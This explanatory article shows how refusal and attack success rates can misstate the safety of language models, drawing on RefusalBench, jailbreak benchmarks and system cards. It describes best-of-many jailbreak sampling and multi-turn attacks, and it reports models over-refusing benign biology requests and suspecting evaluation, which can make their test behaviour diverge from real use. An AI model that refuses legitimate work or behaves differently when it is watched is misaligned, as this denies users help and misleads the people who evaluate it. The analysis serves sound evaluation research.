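# Evaluation metrics that change with the system they measure, such as refusal rates as safety measures

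## How a system can affect its own score

A system-dependent metric is a measurement that the system being measured can change in some way other than by behaving better or worse. One example is a chatbot's refusal rate, the share of test requests it declines. A chatbot that gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones will often decline fewer requests overall, and anyone who equates refusal with safety will then think it has become less safe. Developers rely partly on such figures when deciding whether to release a model, and outsiders use them to compare companies, so a figure that falls when a system improves can lead to bad decisions. Hospitals and police forces have had similar problems with their statistics for much longer.

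Most of the examples below concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a large language model as an AI model that has learned from large amounts of text to do language tasks such as writing, translating or summarising. The model's input is called a prompt and its output is called a response. An evaluation is a systematic assessment of a model, before or after its release. In a safety evaluation, testers give the model prompts, record its responses and count how many went wrong. A benchmark is a standard, fixed set of tasks for evaluating models. In red-teaming, people or programs actively search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour.

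A refusal is a response that declines the request, and the refusal rate is the share of requests a model declines. Over-refusal means declining a request that the model should have answered, such as a nurse's question about the maximum dose of a common painkiller. A violation is a breach of a stated rule, and the violation rate is the share of counted responses, or of whole runs of a task, that contain one. The judge decides which responses are refusals or violations, and may be a person, a program that searches for keywords or another language model.

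### A better model with a lower refusal rate

Suppose testers send the same 100 requests to an old and a new version of a model. The model should decline the 10 harmful requests and answer the 90 benign ones.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (of 10) | 9 | 10 |
| Benign requests refused (of 90) | 21 | 2 |
| All requests refused (of 100) | 30 | 12 |
| Requests handled correctly (of 100) | 78 | 98 |

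The new model is better on both kinds of request. Its refusal rate is 12%, though, where the old model's was 30%, and a reader who equates refusal with safety sees a decline of more than half. The arithmetic shows where the drop comes from. With one harmful request in ten,

refusal rate = 0.1 × (share of harmful requests refused) + 0.9 × (share of benign requests refused)

which gives 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30 for the old model and 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 for the new one. Benign requests carry nine times the weight of harmful ones. A perfect model would score 10% on this test, lower than either version, and a useless model that declined everything would score 100%.

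Most studies of jailbreaking (attempts to get past a model's safeguards) equate safety with refusing harmful prompts, according to Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. An entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* recommends the "reject rate", the share of queries rejected, for safety checks, but says users should pair it with other measures. The OECD does not vet or endorse the catalogue's entries.

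Some models improve on both counts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and is less likely to refuse harmless ones. OpenAI calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning a gain on at least one count with no loss on another. Its main measure here is the safe completion rate, the share of responses and actions that its safety policies allow, which can include responses that aren't refusals. By contrast, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) found that one line of models went from refusing 75% of biology prompts to refusing 91%, while becoming worse at telling risky prompts from benign ones.

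Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is a less clear-cut case. It has safety classifiers, programs that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the company's early figures, which show about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, from safeguards the company describes as equally robust. If so, most of the missing blocks probably protected nobody. But a weaker filter would produce the same drop, so the block count alone can't show whether the safeguards are as robust as before.

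### The general form of a rate

Refusal rates, violation rates and attack success rates (the share of harmful goals that testers get a system to carry out) all have the same form:

score = (number of counted cases that the judge flags) ÷ (number of counted cases)

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 of them (79%) sort cases into two outcomes and use the share with one of those outcomes as their main or only metric.

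It helps to write the form with symbols. Let *P*ᵢ be the prompt in case *i* and *R*ᵢ the system's response to it. Let *c*ᵢ be 1 if the case counts and 0 if it doesn't. Chouldechova and colleagues treat a judge as a function *J*(*R*; *P*) that returns 1 when a response meets the criteria for attack success and 0 otherwise, and the same notation works for refusals and violations. Then

score = Σ *c*ᵢ *J*(*R*ᵢ; *P*ᵢ) ÷ Σ *c*ᵢ

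In a good test, the system affects this formula only through the responses *R*ᵢ it produces, and the score changes because those responses get better or worse. The testers set everything else the same way for every system.

A score can change a lot depending on what the judge flags and which cases count, even when the responses stay the same. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) uses two rates. The over-refusal rate is the share of benign prompts that the model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of toxic prompts that get unsafe content in response. In the worked case, the over-refusal rate falls from 21/90 (23%) to 2/90 (2%). If the one harmful request that the old model failed to refuse got an unsafe answer, the harmful compliance rate falls from 10% to zero, so both rates now move in the right direction.

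Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% doesn't give the second of these rates, because a model may respond to a harmful request with a vague, mistaken or harmless answer, which is neither a refusal nor a success for the attacker. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that, in one set of tests, a system called DrugAgent had an average refusal rate of 8.7% and an average attack success rate of 1.3%, which together account for only a tenth of the responses.

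### Five routes from the system to the score

In practice systems affect the other parts of the formula as well.

A system can affect its own score by changing which cases are counted. When the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable, blocked a request, a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer in its place, so evaluators had to decide whose answers to score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis kept the substitute answers and published a blended score. Another firm, Vals AI, published one score that included them and a second that treated every refusal as a failure. On a test of long tasks called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. One of the evaluators' comparisons with other models used only the tasks that had not triggered the switch, so Fable 5's own safeguards determined which tasks were compared.

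The system may also affect how long each case runs. A case can be a single reply, a long conversation, or hours of work by an agent, which is a model that takes actions through software tools. Longer cases give the system more chances to commit a violation. In OpenAI's tests of Astra against persistent attackers, the attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. A model that slipped on 1% of attempts, independently each time, would pass 99% of the time with one attempt and about 37% of the time with 100, though its behaviour on any single attempt would be the same. OpenAI sets *n* in these tests, but an agent that keeps working where a weaker one would have given up in effect sets its own number of chances to commit a violation.

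A judge may make more mistakes with one system than with another. A program that searches for stock refusal phrases will miss refusals that are worded differently. In a subtler example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests when it had no extra instructions, against 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details in a reply aimed at reducing harm. Anthropic deliberately grades this test strictly, and its grader flagged many replies that actively discouraged drug use. Some of the gap may therefore reflect worse behaviour and some a strict judge's reaction to a particular style, but the share due to each can't be determined from the two percentages alone.

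The refusal rate in the worked case is another example. A program that detects refusals perfectly can still measure safety poorly, because every benign request that the model wrongly declines raises its score. The old model wrongly declines 21 benign requests and the new one declines 2.

A system can also affect the prompts it is tested on. In Anthropic's tests of longer conversations, a second model writes the user's messages. If that simulated user responds to what the tested model has just written, two models with the same starting point can face different prompts from the second turn onwards. Prompts can also depend on earlier systems. OpenAI built its main benchmarks for Astra around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and for a separate test it had other programs write attacks against past GPT models. OpenAI notes that the older models' lower scores on those attacks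 are expected. Because these tests target earlier models' weaknesses, which a new model may not share, some of the new model's lead may come from the choice of prompts.

Finally, a system may behave differently when it recognises a test, in which case its safety score is no longer a reliable guide to how it will behave with real users. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Help Net Security, suspicion of being under evaluation appeared more often in their outputs than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Suspicion doesn't prove that their behaviour changed, but if more capable models are also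 better at spotting tests, the gap between test scores and behaviour in use could widen as models improve.

### The right-direction condition

Not every one of these routes does damage in every test. What matters is whether a metric can punish an improvement, and a simple requirement expresses this:

If system B is at least as good as system A on every case, and better on some, then B never gets a worse score than A.

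This is the right-direction condition. A metric fails it when there is even one real improvement that makes the score worse.

The condition compares systems case by case, so the totals in the worked case are not quite enough to apply it. Suppose also that the two benign requests the new model refuses are among the 21 that the old model refused. Then the new model is at least as good on all 100 requests and better on 20 of them (one harmful and 19 benign). Its refusal rate still falls from 30% to 12%, so the metric fails the condition if a higher rate is supposed to mean a safer model.

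Counting a lower refusal rate as better doesn't fix the metric either. If the old model learned to refuse the tenth harmful request and nothing else changed, its refusal rate would rise from 30% to 31%, and it would score worse despite being safer. The overall refusal rate is a poor safety measure whether higher or lower counts as better, because it combines refusals that should increase with refusals that should decrease.

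Researchers who study classification (sorting items into categories) have a closely related requirement called monotonicity. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) defines it to mean that a correct decision must not lower the score and a mistake must not raise it. *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (2022) sets a stronger version, in which the score must rise with each additional correct decision or each mistake removed. Several popular measures fail the stronger version, including F1, which measures how well a classifier finds the items it is looking for. With two categories, F1 doesn't count items that the classifier correctly leaves alone, so more of them don't raise the score. F1 can still pass the right-direction condition, which only requires that the score not fall.

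Both versions of monotonicity start from a finished table of right and wrong decisions. A metric may work well on that table and still fail when the system influences which decisions enter it, so the routes need separate treatment.

The condition can't be used to judge a system that improves on some cases and gets worse on others, which is common. Without extra instructions, Fable 5.1 had a lower harmless response rate than another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5 (94.67% against 96.67%), but also less over-refusal (0% against 0.59%). Which model is better depends on how much weight one gives each kind of mistake. *Combining Evaluation Metrics via the Unanimous Improvement Ratio* (2014) makes the general point that a verdict is independent of such weights only when no individual measure gets worse. Anthropic reports the two rates separately and leaves readers to weigh them.

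### Noise and gaming

Random noise can also make a better system score worse, but that is a different problem with a different solution. If the 100 requests are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points for the old model's 30% and about 3.2 for the new model's 12%. With 10,000 requests, the standard errors would be a tenth as large, but the gap between the models would stay at around 18 points, so the larger test would only make the reader more confident of the wrong conclusion. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same distinction between reliability, which concerns variation from sample to sample, and validity, which concerns systematic mismeasurement. The margins of error that developers publish with their rates usually concern reliability.

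The failure also doesn't require cheating. In the worked case, the developers may have done the right thing by teaching the model to stop declining harmless questions, but its score fell as a result. Deliberate gaming can also happen with a metric that meets the right-direction condition. For example, a developer could train a model on the answers to a fixed test and raise its score without making it any better in use. The condition rules out penalties for real improvement but doesn't limit unearned gains, and even a metric that gave every system 50% would meet it.

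## What a safety rate is supposed to measure

The right-direction condition assumes that someone can tell when a system has handled a case better. That was easy in the worked case, because the testers had already sorted the 100 requests into harmful and benign. In a real evaluation, people have to decide what safety means, which requests call for a refusal and how to recognise a refusal, and two careful teams may decide differently. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic as saying that when developers call a model safer than its predecessor, they mean it "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

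### From a word to a number

Social scientists have the same difficulty with ideas such as democracy and ideology, which nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt for AI a four-level framework that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in a political science journal in 2001.

The background concept is the whole range of things people mean by a word. For the safety of an AI system, that might include refusing to help with crimes, supporting someone in a mental health crisis and leaving a user's files alone. The systematised concept is one explicit definition chosen from that range. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, a definition that doesn't cover deleting a user's files. The measurement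 instruments are the prompts, judges and scoring rules that apply the definition. This index uses four public evaluations and one of the company's own, which tests whether models still refuse under common attack techniques. The last level is the measurements, which are the resulting numbers.

Separating the definition of safety from its measurement helps clarify disagreements. A critic who thinks that safety must include an agent's side effects disputes the definition, so improving the judge won't resolve the objection. Someone else may accept the definition but think that the judge misses half the refusals. Wallach and colleagues call the first a conceptual debate and the second an operational one. They want the definition written down partly so that people who don't build AI systems can join the conceptual debate, since few outsiders can work out the definition from a scoring program.

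Chouldechova and colleagues show that precision isn't enough for a safety measure. If a team defined undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus", a simple program could measure it perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

Measurement validity is how well a measurement captures what it is said to measure. Researchers have no list of models' true safety levels to check a score against, so they have to collect indirect evidence. They can ask whether the prompts cover what the definition covers (content validity), or whether the score predicts what happens after release (predictive validity). Wallach and colleagues also stress that validity depends on context. A test that works well for a chatbot may be a poor measure of the same model's safety when it runs as an agent with access to someone's email.

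### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this framework to attack success rates, starting with an analogy from medicine. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. These percentages are accurate for the patients studied, but doctors want to know about future patients, so they treat them as estimates of survival rates in a wider population. The population rates being estimated are called estimands. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one, the comparison would be invalid, however many patients took part.

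For attacks on AI systems, three things define the population quantity:

- a goal distribution 𝒟, which specifies the harmful requests of interest and how much weight each one gets;
- a success criterion *s*(*R*; *P*), which is 1 if response *R* to prompt *P* really is undesirable and 0 otherwise;
- the test conditions, such as what the attackers know and what resources they have.

If each request gets one try, the estimand is

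α = probability that *s*(*R*; *P*) = 1, for a prompt *P* drawn from 𝒟

Testers can't observe α. They use a finite list of *n* prompts in place of 𝒟 and a judge *J* in place of *s*, and report (1/*n*) Σ *J*(*R*ᵢ; *P*ᵢ).

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two such rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two requirements. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the estimands (the quantities the rates are meant to measure) are comparable, so that a difference between them would support the claim someone wants to make. The second is that each rate validly measures its own estimand, which fails if, for example, the judge misclassifies one system's responses more often than another's.

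Test conditions alone can change which model looks safest. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 commercial models, first with single prompts and then with conversations in which the attacker could adapt. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high attack success rate on single prompts but the lowest of all in conversation, at about 8%. Anthropic's models did best on single prompts, with rates in the low single digits, but their rates rose to between 11% and 16% in conversation. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had a rate of 88% in conversation with its reasoning mode off and roughly half that with it on. A rate reported with only a model's name therefore doesn't fully specify what is being measured.

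Differences in goal distributions make it hard to compare categories of harm. If a model complies with 60% of the prompts about adult content and 30% of those about crime, it may be weaker on adult content, or the crime prompts may be harder to comply with for reasons unrelated to safety, or the adult-content prompts may be harder tests of its safeguards. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a novice-level test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. Comparing categories makes more sense if both sets of prompts come from real use, because the rates then describe how often the model misbehaves with actual users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) try to approximate real use before a model is released.

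### One try against 392

Two attack success rates measure different things if the attacks get different numbers of tries. For example, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared their attack method with an established rival on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older Meta model. They reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for the rival, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined how the study calculated these numbers. For the rival method, 0.31 was the share of prompts on which a single response succeeded. For the new method, the researchers generated 392 responses to each prompt, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted the prompt as a success if the judge flagged that response.

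If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

probability of at least one success in *K* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *K* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* = 0.01, that chance is 1% for one try, 39% for 50 tries and 98% for 392. A method that almost never works on a given try can therefore have a near-perfect score, so the two rates can't establish whether the new method was better than its rival. A fairer comparison would allow the rival 392 tries as well.

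Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 49 responses from each of many sampling settings, which control how random a model's output is. On the 13B model, the single-try rate stayed at around 0.2 except at the most random settings, but the best-of-49 rate climbed with randomness because the chance of success was spread over more prompts. Some prompts that had often worked now worked less often, while others that had almost never worked now worked occasionally.

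A made-up example with 100 prompts shows how much this matters.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on each try | 100% on 20 prompts, 0% on the other 80 | 10% on every prompt |
| Single-try rate | 20% | 10% |
| Best-of-49 rate | 20% | 99% |

Model B looks twice as safe as Model A on the single-try rate and about five times worse on the best-of-49 rate. Both rates are correct, and which one a developer should care about depends on whether harm is likely to come from people who ask once or people who keep asking.

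Repeated tries also make it harder to tell how much an attack method adds. Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 methods on eight models, allowing each method about 50 tries per prompt but giving the unaltered prompts only one. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unaltered prompts 50 tries too, on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in Chu's study, and the success rate was 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others had scored below 0.6.

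The 0.83 comes from a very random sampling setting and a different judge from the one in the original study, and Chouldechova and colleagues say it can't be compared directly with the 0.88. Still, it is a good reason to include repeated plain prompts as a baseline whenever an attack method gets many tries.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test at an ordinary sampling setting, sending 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each. One judge marked at least one response as successful for every request, and a stricter judge did so for half of them. Some of the responses were incoherent or off topic. The formula for repeated tries also applies to a judge's mistakes, so even a judge that rarely errs is likely to flag at least one harmless response among 100.

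In another of their experiments, one attack method led another by 32 percentage points when it could use up to 25 responses per request and the other could use only one. When both could use five, the first method trailed by 50 points. The researchers had also changed how the first method organised its tries, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. They don't claim that the differences are statistically significant, though a swing of 82 points on 50 requests is hard to attribute to chance.

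Papers don't name these rates consistently. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 30 of 100 prompts, with no overlap. The share of prompts on which at least one attack works is 60%, but the success rate of the best single attack is 30%. Chouldechova and colleagues found papers using "Top-1" for both kinds of figure. They also found that many papers don't define their rates clearly, and that the published code often leaves out the calculation.

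### Harmful prompts that are not harmful

Two rates can be intended to measure the same quantity and still measure it poorly, often because their prompts don't belong to the population they are supposed to represent.

Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 kinds of content that AI companies' usage policies restrict. Even on a single try with no attack, models complied with 31% to 52% of the prompts, and with 80% or more in some categories. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the prompts weren't harmful. One prompt in the adult content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which the policies don't forbid on any reasonable reading.

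Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts on political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the prompts asked whether the model *could* do something, such as draft policy proposals for a candidate, without giving the details it would need. Another model, Llama 3, asked for more information in response to that request and refused the one prompt that was a clear violation.

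Chu and colleagues had reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on two OpenAI models, despite the company's explicit ban. But on the three prompts whose status is clear, a perfect model would refuse one and answer two. If the judge counts every answer as a successful attack, that model gets an attack success rate of 67%, while a model that refuses everything gets 0%. If the second model learned to answer the two acceptable prompts, its score would get worse, so the test fails the right-direction condition.

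The seven borderline prompts also raise a question of interpretation. OpenAI's policy forbade users to "perform or facilitate" certain political activities, and general advice may or may not count as facilitating. A more accurate judge can't resolve this, because someone has to decide what the policy means before anyone can measure how often a model breaks it.

### When the same score means different things

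Even if two systems face the same valid prompts under the same conditions, their scores may not mean the same thing. Measurement invariance is the requirement that they do. Two systems with the same true level of safety should get the same score on average, whichever systems they are:

expected score, given the true level and the system = expected score, given the true level

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of giving all children the same intelligence test in a language that only some of them speak. A low score may reflect low ability in one child and unfamiliar vocabulary in another. Likewise, if a developer has trained only the newer of two models on a benchmark's contents, their scores no longer mean the same thing. Comparable scores don't always require identical procedures. To compare how toxic a system's output is in English and French, testers need the same definition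 of toxicity but different prompts and probably different judges.

A system-dependent metric is by definition not invariant, so it can give different scores to models that are equal on what it is supposed to measure. Suppose two models each refuse all 10 harmful requests in a test of 100 requests. They handle the harmful requests equally well, but if one also refuses 2 benign requests and the other refuses 21, their overall refusal rates are 12% and 31%.

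A metric can break invariance and still rank systems correctly, for example if it scores every safer system a few points too high. It fails the right-direction condition only if the extra effect lowers the score by more than a real improvement raises it.

Survey researchers usually test for invariance one question at a time. For each question, they check whether people from different groups who have the same overall level of whatever the survey measures tend to answer alike. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) includes such a test for seven questions about AI agents in online dating. Two of the questions worked differently in the survey's two language versions, but allowing for this barely changed the main results. The two questions behind the study's main finding worked the same way for men and women, which supports interpreting the gap between them as a real difference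 in attitude.

The same check is harder for AI models because it starts from systems known to be at the same level. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) faces this problem with translated benchmarks. The language of a test affects how well models do on it, so there is no clear way to match their ability across languages. The paper compares the rank order of the questions instead. The researchers knew of no earlier work that had systematically tested language-model benchmarks for invariance across languages.

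*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) uses a statistical model to separate four influences that an ordinary attack success rate mixes together: the general robustness of each model configuration, the difficulty of each prompt, the general difficulty of each language, and any further gap that affects a particular prompt in a particular language. The data are 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations in 10 languages. Contrary to the usual expectation, 22 of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training text. Severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme gaps for individual prompts, so the raw rates in those languages partly reflected translation quality.

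An analysis like Koyejo's needs the result for every prompt. If a developer publishes only an overall percentage, outsiders cannot check whether that percentage means the same thing for each model.

### Better safeguards and safer systems

A deployed AI product usually contains more than a model. It may also have separate filters for requests and responses, and staff who ban abusive accounts. Developers often test these safeguards separately. Wu, Zhang and Yu argued in September 2026 that better safeguard scores don't show that the deployed system is safer. In the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues, the score and the claim have different estimands, because the score covers only part of the system that the claim is about.

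A filter can block more harmful requests than another filter and still leave the system less safe. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests by itself. Filter X blocks 80 of the 100, all of which the model would have refused anyway. Filter Y blocks only 50, but these include the 10 that the model would have answered. The system with X therefore still answers 10 harmful requests and the system with Y answers none, even though X has the better score.

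*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) found a case of misplaced credit in assistants for biology research. Two set-ups, each a model with an added controller, passed a test of whether they blocked risky requests more often than matched benign ones. The researchers traced the result to its sources and found that the model provider's own behaviour contributed 55.3 percentage points, while the two controllers contributed −4.3 and 0. The set-ups may also have blocked a lot of legitimate work. The upper confidence limits for the share of matched benign requests blocked were 51.8% and 40.9%, above the study's limit of 20%. The paper concludes that testers should evaluate the whole route from the user to the answer.

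Other safeguard scores fall short because they measure a stand-in for harmful behaviour. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) shows that even when a filter ranks cases perfectly by such a stand-in, how well it ranks them by the behaviour itself could fall anywhere within a range. To find out where, testers need to measure both the stand-in and the behaviour on the same cases.

Developers sometimes have to test safeguards separately, but they can still combine the results into an estimate for the whole system. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes measuring how much time testers need to get past a developer's safeguards. Constantly banning the testers' accounts would interrupt their work and make the results erratic, so the developer leaves the accounts open, tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds time to their totals. To decide how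 much time to add, the developer runs a second evaluation that estimates how long a ban would delay an attacker. The adjusted totals estimate the effort needed to defeat all the safeguards together.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models and deployments. It recommends that companies use shared benchmarks, publish how often their safeguards block benign prompts, and report separately on each major way they deploy a model.

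### Looking for failures without measuring a rate

A red-teamer could fairly reply that much of this is irrelevant to their work. Getting a model to do something dangerous once shows that it can happen, and the developer can start fixing the problem without knowing how common it is. Chouldechova and colleagues agree, calling such a finding an existence proof and not applying their requirements to it. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) also accepts that a failure found in an adversarial test can matter without an estimate of its prevalence.

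The reply works for the claim that a failure exists, but not for the claim that a new model has fewer of them. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that an attacker's claim needs only one example, while a defender's claim implicitly covers every attack. By the formula for repeated tries, a model that fails on 1% of them has about a 60% chance of getting through 50 without a failure, but only about a 5% chance of getting through 300. "No failures found" is therefore much stronger evidence after 300 tries than after 50, and a developer that reports it without the number of tries leaves out most of the information needed to interpret it.

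## Refusal rates used as safety scores

A refusal rate is easy to measure, and it suited the way developers used to train chatbots. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), large language models were traditionally trained either to help as fully as possible or to refuse outright, depending on whether the safety policy allowed the request. If a model does only those two things, its refusal rate on a list of forbidden requests is the share it handled correctly.

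A list of only harmful requests contains nothing the model should answer, so a model that refuses everything scores 100%. Suppose a developer retrains that model so that it answers 95 of every 100 benign requests, but also one of every 100 harmful ones. Most people would call this a large improvement, but the list has no benign requests, so the only visible change is a drop in the score from 100% to 99%.

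### Early tests for over-refusal

XSTest (2024), by Röttger and colleagues, was the first benchmark for over-refusal, with 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories. Weidener and colleagues summarise its results as showing that models refused plainly safe requests when the wording resembled something unsafe. Cui and colleagues extended the idea to 80,000 prompts and 32 models in OR-Bench (2025), and found that models with stronger safety training tended to over-refuse more. Both benchmarks predate the models now in use, but their lasting contribution is the practice of measuring refusals of benign prompts separately.

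Even models with the same over-refusal rate can differ in how consistently they refuse. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) tested whether a model that accepts one wording of a harmless request also accepts its paraphrases, using about 10,000 prompts. Two small open models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B, each refused about 4.7% of the prompts. For Mistral 7B, 41% of those refusals passed the study's threshold for conflict with similar prompts that the model had accepted, compared with 0.4% for Qwen 3 8B. However, the conflict score uses each model's own word probabilities, so it also depends partly on the system it measures, and some of the gap may be unrelated to consistency.

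### RefusalBench

RefusalBench, which Weidener and colleagues ran in May 2026, is a more direct test of whether refusal rates rank models by safety. Its 141 prompts form 47 matched triples. The prompts in each triple are requests for the same kind of help with protein design and differ mainly in the target protein. In the benign version, the target is a human protein with no biosecurity flags. In the borderline version, it is a protein from a serious pathogen, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. In the dual-use version, it is a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. "Dual-use" means that the same knowledge can serve legitimate research or do harm.

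The researchers sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models, with a one-line instruction to act as a helpful computational biology assistant. Six requests timed out, leaving 13,389 responses. A panel of language models, none from the same company as the model being judged, rated each response on a five-step scale: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal (such as answering a narrower question), direct refusal, and no usable response.

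A separate control set has 15 prompts that ask for plainly harmful help, with no medical, defensive or research purpose. The researchers expected a well-behaved model to refuse these at least 95% of the time, and eight of the 19 models tested did. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 tries.

On the main prompts, overall refusal rates ran from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. To check whether the models were refusing the right prompts, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J, a measure from medical testing:

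J = share of risky prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

In medicine, this is the share of sick patients that a test flags minus the share of healthy patients that it flags by mistake. A perfect model has a J of 1. A model that refuses everything has a J of 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that answers everything. A model that refuses at random also averages zero, whatever its refusal rate. With the dual-use prompts as the risky ones, the results for four of the models are:

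- Kimi K2.6: 0.953 − 0.915 = 0.038
- Grok 4.20: 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787
- Claude Opus 4.5: 1.000 − 0.329 = 0.671
- Claude Opus 4.7: 1.000 − 0.766 = 0.234

The table below compares the two rankings for the eight models that refused most often.

| Model | All prompts refused | Rank by refusal | J | Rank by J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 1 | 0.04 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 2 | 0.23 | 7 |
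| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 3= | 0.67 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 3= | 0.67 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 5 | 0.68 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 6 | 0.30 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 7 | 0.79 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 8 | 0.38 | 5 |

Kimi falls from first place to 13th, and Grok rises from seventh to first. Among the seven models that refuse most, the two rankings are nearly opposite, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. Across all 19 models, the correlation is about +0.8, because a model that refuses almost nothing can't have a high J either. So the refusal rate separates models that screen biology requests from models that hardly screen them, but it does badly at separating careful screening from blanket refusal.

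The overall rate also has no obvious target. A model that refused all the dual-use prompts and none of the benign ones would score between 33% and 67%, depending on how many of the borderline third it refused. Five of the 19 models scored above that range.

The refusal rate of the Claude Opus models, mentioned earlier, rose from 75% to 91%. All three versions refused every dual-use prompt, so version 4.7 had no room to improve there. Its refusals of benign prompts rose from 33% to 77%. By the majority of five trials, it refused everything version 4.6 refused and 23 more prompts, 21 of them benign and two borderline. Going from 4.7 back to 4.6 would come close to a real violation of the right-direction condition, because it would correct 21 mistakes while the refusal rate fell by 16 points. Whether anything would get worse depends on whether a model should refuse the two borderline prompts.

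### How far to trust the ranking by J

J removes the reward for refusing everything, but it depends on someone having sorted the prompts correctly. The dual-use prompts in RefusalBench all have a legitimate research setting. For example, a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin could be the start of an antidote, so refusing to help design the protein isn't clearly right.

Suppose the best policy is to answer such prompts and refuse only those in the control set. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came fairly close to this, refusing 4% of the benign prompts, 17% of the dual-use ones and 96% of the controls. Its J is 0.13 if the dual-use prompts count as risky and 0.92 if the controls do, which moves it from eighth place to second. The same change moves GPT-5.4 Mini from fifth place to 16th, because it refused 42% of the dual-use prompts but only 11% of the controls. A model that moved closer to the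 best policy by helping with more of the legitimate dual-use requests would lose points on the main version of J, so J can fail the right-direction condition too.

Weidener and colleagues report both versions and prefer the one with dual-use prompts, because they consider telling apart two similarly worded requests harder, and more important for biosecurity, than spotting an obviously dangerous one. Several results hold either way: Grok comes first, Kimi is near the bottom, and Opus 4.7 is far below the two earlier Opus models.

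J also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. Grok scores higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it refused only 3% of the benign prompts, while Sonnet refused 32%. But Grok failed to refuse 18% of the dual-use prompts, and Sonnet refused them all. If failing to refuse a dual-use prompt is more than about 1.6 times as bad as refusing a benign one, Sonnet scores higher. Many people would use a higher weight than that for biological risks.

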